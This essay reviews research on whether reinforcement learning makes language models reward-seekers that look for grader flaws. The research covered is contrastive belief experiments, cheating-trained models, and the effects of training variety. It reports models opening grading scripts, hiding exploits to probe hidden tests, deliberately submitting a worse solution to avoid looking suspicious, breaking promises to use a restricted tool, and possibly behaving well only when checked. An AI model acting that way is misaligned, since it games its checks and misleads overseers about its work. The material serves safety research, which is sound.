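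A low starting rate for an exploit is harder for a developer to interpret because a model may combine skills it already has. A coding model already knows how to edit files and how test suites report their results. If it has never combined the two to fake a pass, a search of its outputs won't find that exploit, even though it uses both skills every day.

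## Whether training produces a policy that looks for grader errors itself

A coding model may have the skills to fake a passing result but no tendency to combine them. If training makes it routinely consider how its work will be graded, it no longer has to find each exploit by chance and could work out ones that never came up in training.

Most of the protection from a low starting probability would then disappear. The three-step exploit that tampers with a test file had a starting probability of 10⁻¹² for a policy that isn't trying to beat the tests. If a policy tries to beat them in one answer in 10,000, and then takes each step half of the time, it will produce the full sequence in one answer in 80,000, or about 125 times in a run of ten million samples. At the starting probability, the exploit would almost certainly never appear in a run of that size. Any other exploit that the policy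 can think of becomes more likely in the same way.

A policy that looks for grader errors would be doing its own search, even though training had only built what Millidge calls an amortized optimizer. This search would be much weaker than argmax search, because the policy would consider a handful of ideas rather than every possible output. But it could continue after training ends, when no further updates correct the policy. Turner and Baker's warning about grader-optimizers would then apply to an agent that nobody designed to be a grader-optimizer.

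### How a model-free method can train a network that pursues reward

Turner limited the claim that reward is not the optimization target to model-free policy-gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and PPO, which adjust a policy without learning to predict what its actions will lead to. One critic replied that the resulting policy may still predict and plan, because the training algorithm is distinct from the algorithm the network learns to run.

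The critic's example comes from meta-learning, the study of systems that learn how to learn. In a version with invented figures, a machine has two levers. One pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and after every round there is a 1% chance that these rates swap. If REINFORCE trains a simple network with no inputs while the left lever is better, the network learns to pull left. After a swap, it keeps pulling left until further training slowly shifts it to the right lever. Turner's description of reward as a chisel fits this network well.

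Now suppose the network has a memory, sees its past choices and payouts, and trains with the same algorithm through many swaps. After a long run of wins, one loss raises the probability that the levers have swapped to about 5%. A second loss in a row raises it to 20%, and a third to just over 50%. The policy that earns the most therefore switches after three losses, and training pushes the network towards that rule. Once it has learned the rule, the network switches levers without any change to its weights. It behaves as if it had a model of the levers, although REINFORCE contains none.

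The network can therefore exploit errors that never occurred in training. If someone connects the trained network to a machine whose faulty display shows a win whenever the right-hand lever moves, the network will settle on that lever soon after first trying it. It will do this even though no training update reinforced exploiting a faulty display. The simple network would keep pulling the left-hand lever.

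The example proves only that this can happen. It depends on payouts that change often enough to make tracking them worthwhile and a network that receives them as input. A language model's input rarely includes its own score but often includes test results, and its training data contains a great deal about how developers train and grade models.

The network's behaviour on the original machine also doesn't show what it aims at. It might be estimating which lever pays, or it might have learned a fixed rule of switching after three losses. One way to tell is to inform the network that the levers' payouts have just swapped. A network that works out where the payouts are could change its choice at once, while one following the fixed rule would switch only after three losses.

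### Changing what a model believes about its grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a joint project of OpenAI and Apollo Research, ran a similar test on language models. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards.

The researchers fine-tuned models on thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles and internal memos, that described the grader's preferences as established facts. They did this rather than state the preferences in the prompt because a capable model may disbelieve a prompt or suspect a test. The documents covered only what people and graders wanted and never showed an AI system acting on it, so the model had no example to copy.

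Early trials with one preference at a time failed. A model that the researchers had trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain coding style. It concluded that the leadership must want the law followed, and adopted the style. The final method therefore sets two authorities against each other. In one copy of the model, the documents describe a grader that prefers feature f and another authority, such as users, that prefers the opposite. A second copy gets the reverse. The measure is

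grader gap = (rate of f when the grader prefers f) − (rate of f when the other authority prefers f)

A model that ignores both authorities has a gap near zero, and one that always sides with the grader has a gap of 100 percentage points.

The main experiment used checkpoints (saved versions) from a single reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. The features were coding style choices with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the checkpoints increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. Their preferences among users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law changed comparatively little, so the model had not just become more obedient to everyone.

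A second experiment concerned honesty rather than style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but then needed the tool to finish the task.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In each case the documents gave OpenAI's leadership the opposite preference. The belief about the grader multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and by about 68 at the late one. The late checkpoint already broke its promise nearly 87% of the time before reading any documents, so almost all of the change came from the documents about a grader that rewards honesty. The early checkpoint broke fewer promises after either set of documents than before. The researchers suspect that so much text about honesty made honesty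 more prominent in general.

Fine-tuning changed one of the late checkpoint's beliefs, and its behaviour changed to match, which is hard to explain if the checkpoint had only habits that happened to score well in training. This is evidence against the strongest version of the chisel view, on which the policy need never represent its grader. But the method can't show why the model follows the grader. The model might value approval for its own sake or want it to protect some other goal, and Højmark and colleagues deliberately count both as reward-seeking.

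The experiment's documents also described what the grader rewarded, which a search would have to discover, and the model acted on that information. Discovering a grader's flaw without being told is harder, and a model could be very sensitive to what it knows its grader rewards without being good at finding flaws.

The researchers checked their measure on models whose aims they had some reason to think they knew. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights: one to please users, one to please graders and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the measure identified the right authority for each. They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to cheat. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), reports that this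 training raised gpt-oss-120b's average grader gap on one style feature from 33 to 86 points. The gap changed far less in the other model, which was based on Kimi K2.5 and which Redwood had judged to have learned the cheating less fully.

A model that has learned to cheat on tests can also start giving more weight to its grader's coding preferences. Mild exploits could plausibly lead to general reward-seeking in this way, though Redwood deliberately trained these models to cheat.

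The trend in o3 may not be typical. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after its reinforcement learning on automatically checkable tasks, and did not find the effect. Olmo's training may have been too short or too narrow to produce it, or the model may not have been capable enough to benefit from thinking about graders. A single course project can't separate these explanations, but it shows that reinforcement learning on checkable tasks doesn't always make a model more reward-seeking.

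### Following the grader and exploiting it

The grader gap is not a rate of cheating. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) complains that people keep confusing reward-seeking with reward hacking, and gives examples of each without the other. The system steering a boat in a racing game hacked its reward by going in circles to collect points, but it had no concept of a grader and so couldn't be reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model, in the other example, notices that it could write the expected answers into its program, but solves the problem properly because it reasons that a grader would probably catch this.

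Reward-seeking can reduce the number of exploits when the grader is good, but it makes the agent's honesty depend on how good the grader is and how good the agent believes it is. A reward-seeker may abandon honest work as soon as it notices a flaw in the grader, while an agent that works honestly out of habit will continue to do so as long as exploiting the flaw isn't reinforced.

Some models do look for information about their graders. Højmark and colleagues report that the o3 checkpoints opened the grading script or ran searches aimed at the grader in up to a third of samples on tasks designed to bring this out. In one transcript, the model answered 4 when a user asked for an odd number, after a stray block of data described a grader that rewarded even ones. The researchers chose striking transcripts, so these show what the checkpoints could do rather than their usual behavior.

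The same paper collects reports on newer systems. The evaluation organization METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about a hidden set of tests. This is close to searching for grader errors, since the model was gathering information that would help it later. Anthropic's Claude Mythos obtained the correct answers to a task without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A policy that had only learned to repeat high-scoring outputs would have no obvious reason to lower its own score.

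Behaviour of this kind doesn't settle what happens inside the network, but Anthropic's work on Claude Fable 5 provides more direct evidence. Researchers there found that the model represents easily exploited environments differently from others, and that this distinction grew during training. When they suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell, so the model was evidently using that representation to earn reward. However, some of the reward may have come from honest work that the representation made easier, such as anticipating what a test would check.

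A related monitor detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of the training episodes sampled from Claude Opus 4.8. In some of these episodes, the model wrote nothing about grading, so developers who only read its reasoning would miss them.

### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for quantifying the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. A trait can be anything from a turn of phrase to a habit of reasoning about the grader. The framework predicts that spreading a fixed amount of compute over more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking.

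Suppose a training run has 10,000 updates, divided equally among its environments. A local habit, such as a trick for one kind of puzzle, gets stronger only from updates in its own environment. A general strategy also gets stronger from updates in other environments, but each of those has only 20% as much effect.

| Number of environments | Updates that strengthen a local habit | Equivalent updates that strengthen the general strategy in the same environment |
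|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 2,800 |
| 100 | 100 | 2,080 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 2,008 |

More variety eliminates nearly all practice of local habits but barely weakens the general strategy. The figures depend on the assumption that the policy already uses the strategy often enough for updates to strengthen it.

The toy model in *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion. It lets training run until every skill has stopped improving, so local habits aren't held back by too little practice. In a single environment, reward-seeking can win because it succeeds more often from the start or because it improves faster. With many environments, gains in one carry over to others. If reward-seeking starts with an advantage in skill, the number of environments it needs to win follows roughly a straight line against its starting probability on a log-log plot. The model assumes that practice without thinking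 about reward doesn't improve performance when the policy does think about it, an assumption that *Physics of RL* calls unrealistic. One commenter added that a policy might not learn reward-seeking at all if reward-seeking only works on top of local skills that the policy needs anyway.

One objection is that many harmless skills also work in every environment. A commenter gave the example of arithmetic, which transfers well and has nothing to do with reward. Reading the instructions carefully is another example. Variety in training favours general strategies over local tricks, but we can't infer from that whether the policy will learn to do what the grader rewards or what the user asked.

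A reward-seeking policy and an honest policy earn different rewards only where the grader is wrong, so the size of the reward-seeker's advantage in training depends on the grader's error rate. Suppose that 2% of tasks have a flawed grader, and that on those tasks a reward-seeker averages 1 point and an honest policy 0.5. Averaged over all tasks, the reward-seeker earns 0.01 points more. If we treat the two strategies like two outputs of a tabular policy, a reward-seeking strategy that starts out a million times rarer than the honest one needs a training time of about 1,380 under the natural gradient to become equally common. An equally rare exploit that earns a full point more needs only 13.8.

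Accurate graders therefore greatly delay reward-seeking, even when the strategy transfers to every task. But the calculation leaves out any benefit of reward-seeking on tasks with sound graders. Thinking about what the tests will cover may help a model write better programs, in which case training could favour reward-seeking even with perfect tests. And if both strategies earn exactly the same reward, training cannot penalize the reward-seeker for its reasons. Højmark and colleagues expect this to make reward-seeking hard to remove, because further training may only correct the model's beliefs about what earns reward.

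According to *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, training strengthens a pattern of thought to the extent that it leads to behaviour that causes the pattern to be selected. Wanting a high score is one such pattern, but training would favour others for the same reason. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that some motivations close to reward-seeking are at least about as plausible and carry different risks. So even if we could perfectly predict which behaviour training will produce, we would not know the aim behind it.

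### The same rewards can produce different policies

Several experiments support the view that the reward doesn't determine what a policy learns. In tabular simulations, Soubki and colleagues kept the reward function identical and varied only how common a trait was at first and how strongly it correlated with high-quality answers. The trait developed differently in each case.

A more surprising demonstration comes from *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, which Ariana Azarbal, Victor Gillioz and Alex Turner published in 2025. They asked whether a model could learn to cheat from training that rewards only honest work:

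1. They gave a language model a system prompt that encouraged it to cheat on programming tests, and collected its answers.
2. They threw away every answer that cheated.
3. They trained the model on the remaining honest answers, after removing the system prompt that had encouraged cheating.

After training, the model cheated more often, even on new problems of the same kind. None of the programs it had learned from involved cheating, but the reasoning that came with them included more discussion of cheating than usual, and training reinforced both the programs and the reasoning.

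No grader error caused this, so it isn't an example of adversarial pressure in the sense used here. But it undermines the assumption that a model that cheats must have been rewarded for cheating. It also means that correcting every score would not be enough to stop a policy from thinking about exploits. The experiment measured how often the model cheated and what its reasoning contained, which leaves open whether the model had acquired an aim of scoring well or only a habit of mentioning the tests.

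In *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming without Modifying the Specification*, Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues (2025) used the effect to reduce misbehaviour. They generated answers under a prompt that discouraged misbehaviour, then trained the model as though it had given those answers to a prompt that allowed it. The faulty training signals rewarded behaviour such as passing incorrect tests or flattering the user. The model learned to do these things much less than it did under ordinary training, even though the signals had not been corrected.

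The discouraging prompt may make the policy sample fewer exploits, which leaves the faulty grader fewer to reinforce. Training on those samples under a prompt that permits misbehaviour may then teach the model to behave well even then. Neither effect would help against argmax search, which picks the highest-scoring option however the policy came to produce it. The result is good evidence for Turner's view that the computation behind an answer matters as much as the score, and it fits with the effect of giving permission to cheat in Anthropic's study of production training. But the experiments measured only misbehaviour, and a model that misbehaves less might still be choosing answers by what it expects the grader to reward.

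*Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that exploration determines which motivations the reward evaluates. If a policy solves a problem to meet the user's needs and never to raise its score, training has no reward-seeking to reinforce. Christiano's objection applies here too, because training would eventually amplify even a rare thought about the score if it gave a small but steady advantage. Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, urges humility about methods that target motivations rather than actions, because their effects are still hard to predict.

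Simpler agents are also hard to predict. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents on more than 100 sequences of tasks and tested them in over 250 unfamiliar environments. Salient features of the environment strongly influenced which goals the agents appeared to pursue. An agent's training score may therefore be a poor predictor of what it will do elsewhere.

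A capable policy might also influence its own training, like Turner's agent that avoids the blueberry. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports something similar in a real language model. In some transcripts, GLM-5.3 reasons unprompted that training could reinforce a bad action and make similar actions more likely later, and it takes this into account when deciding what to do.

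In these examples the model seems to be protecting goals that its developers share. An honest policy that avoids exploits for this reason would give a flawed grader fewer exploits to reinforce. But a policy could use the same reasoning to protect a bad goal. If it prefers exploits, it could avoid them whenever it expects people to check its work. The raters would then never see the exploits, so retraining the grader on their judgments would not correct its errors.
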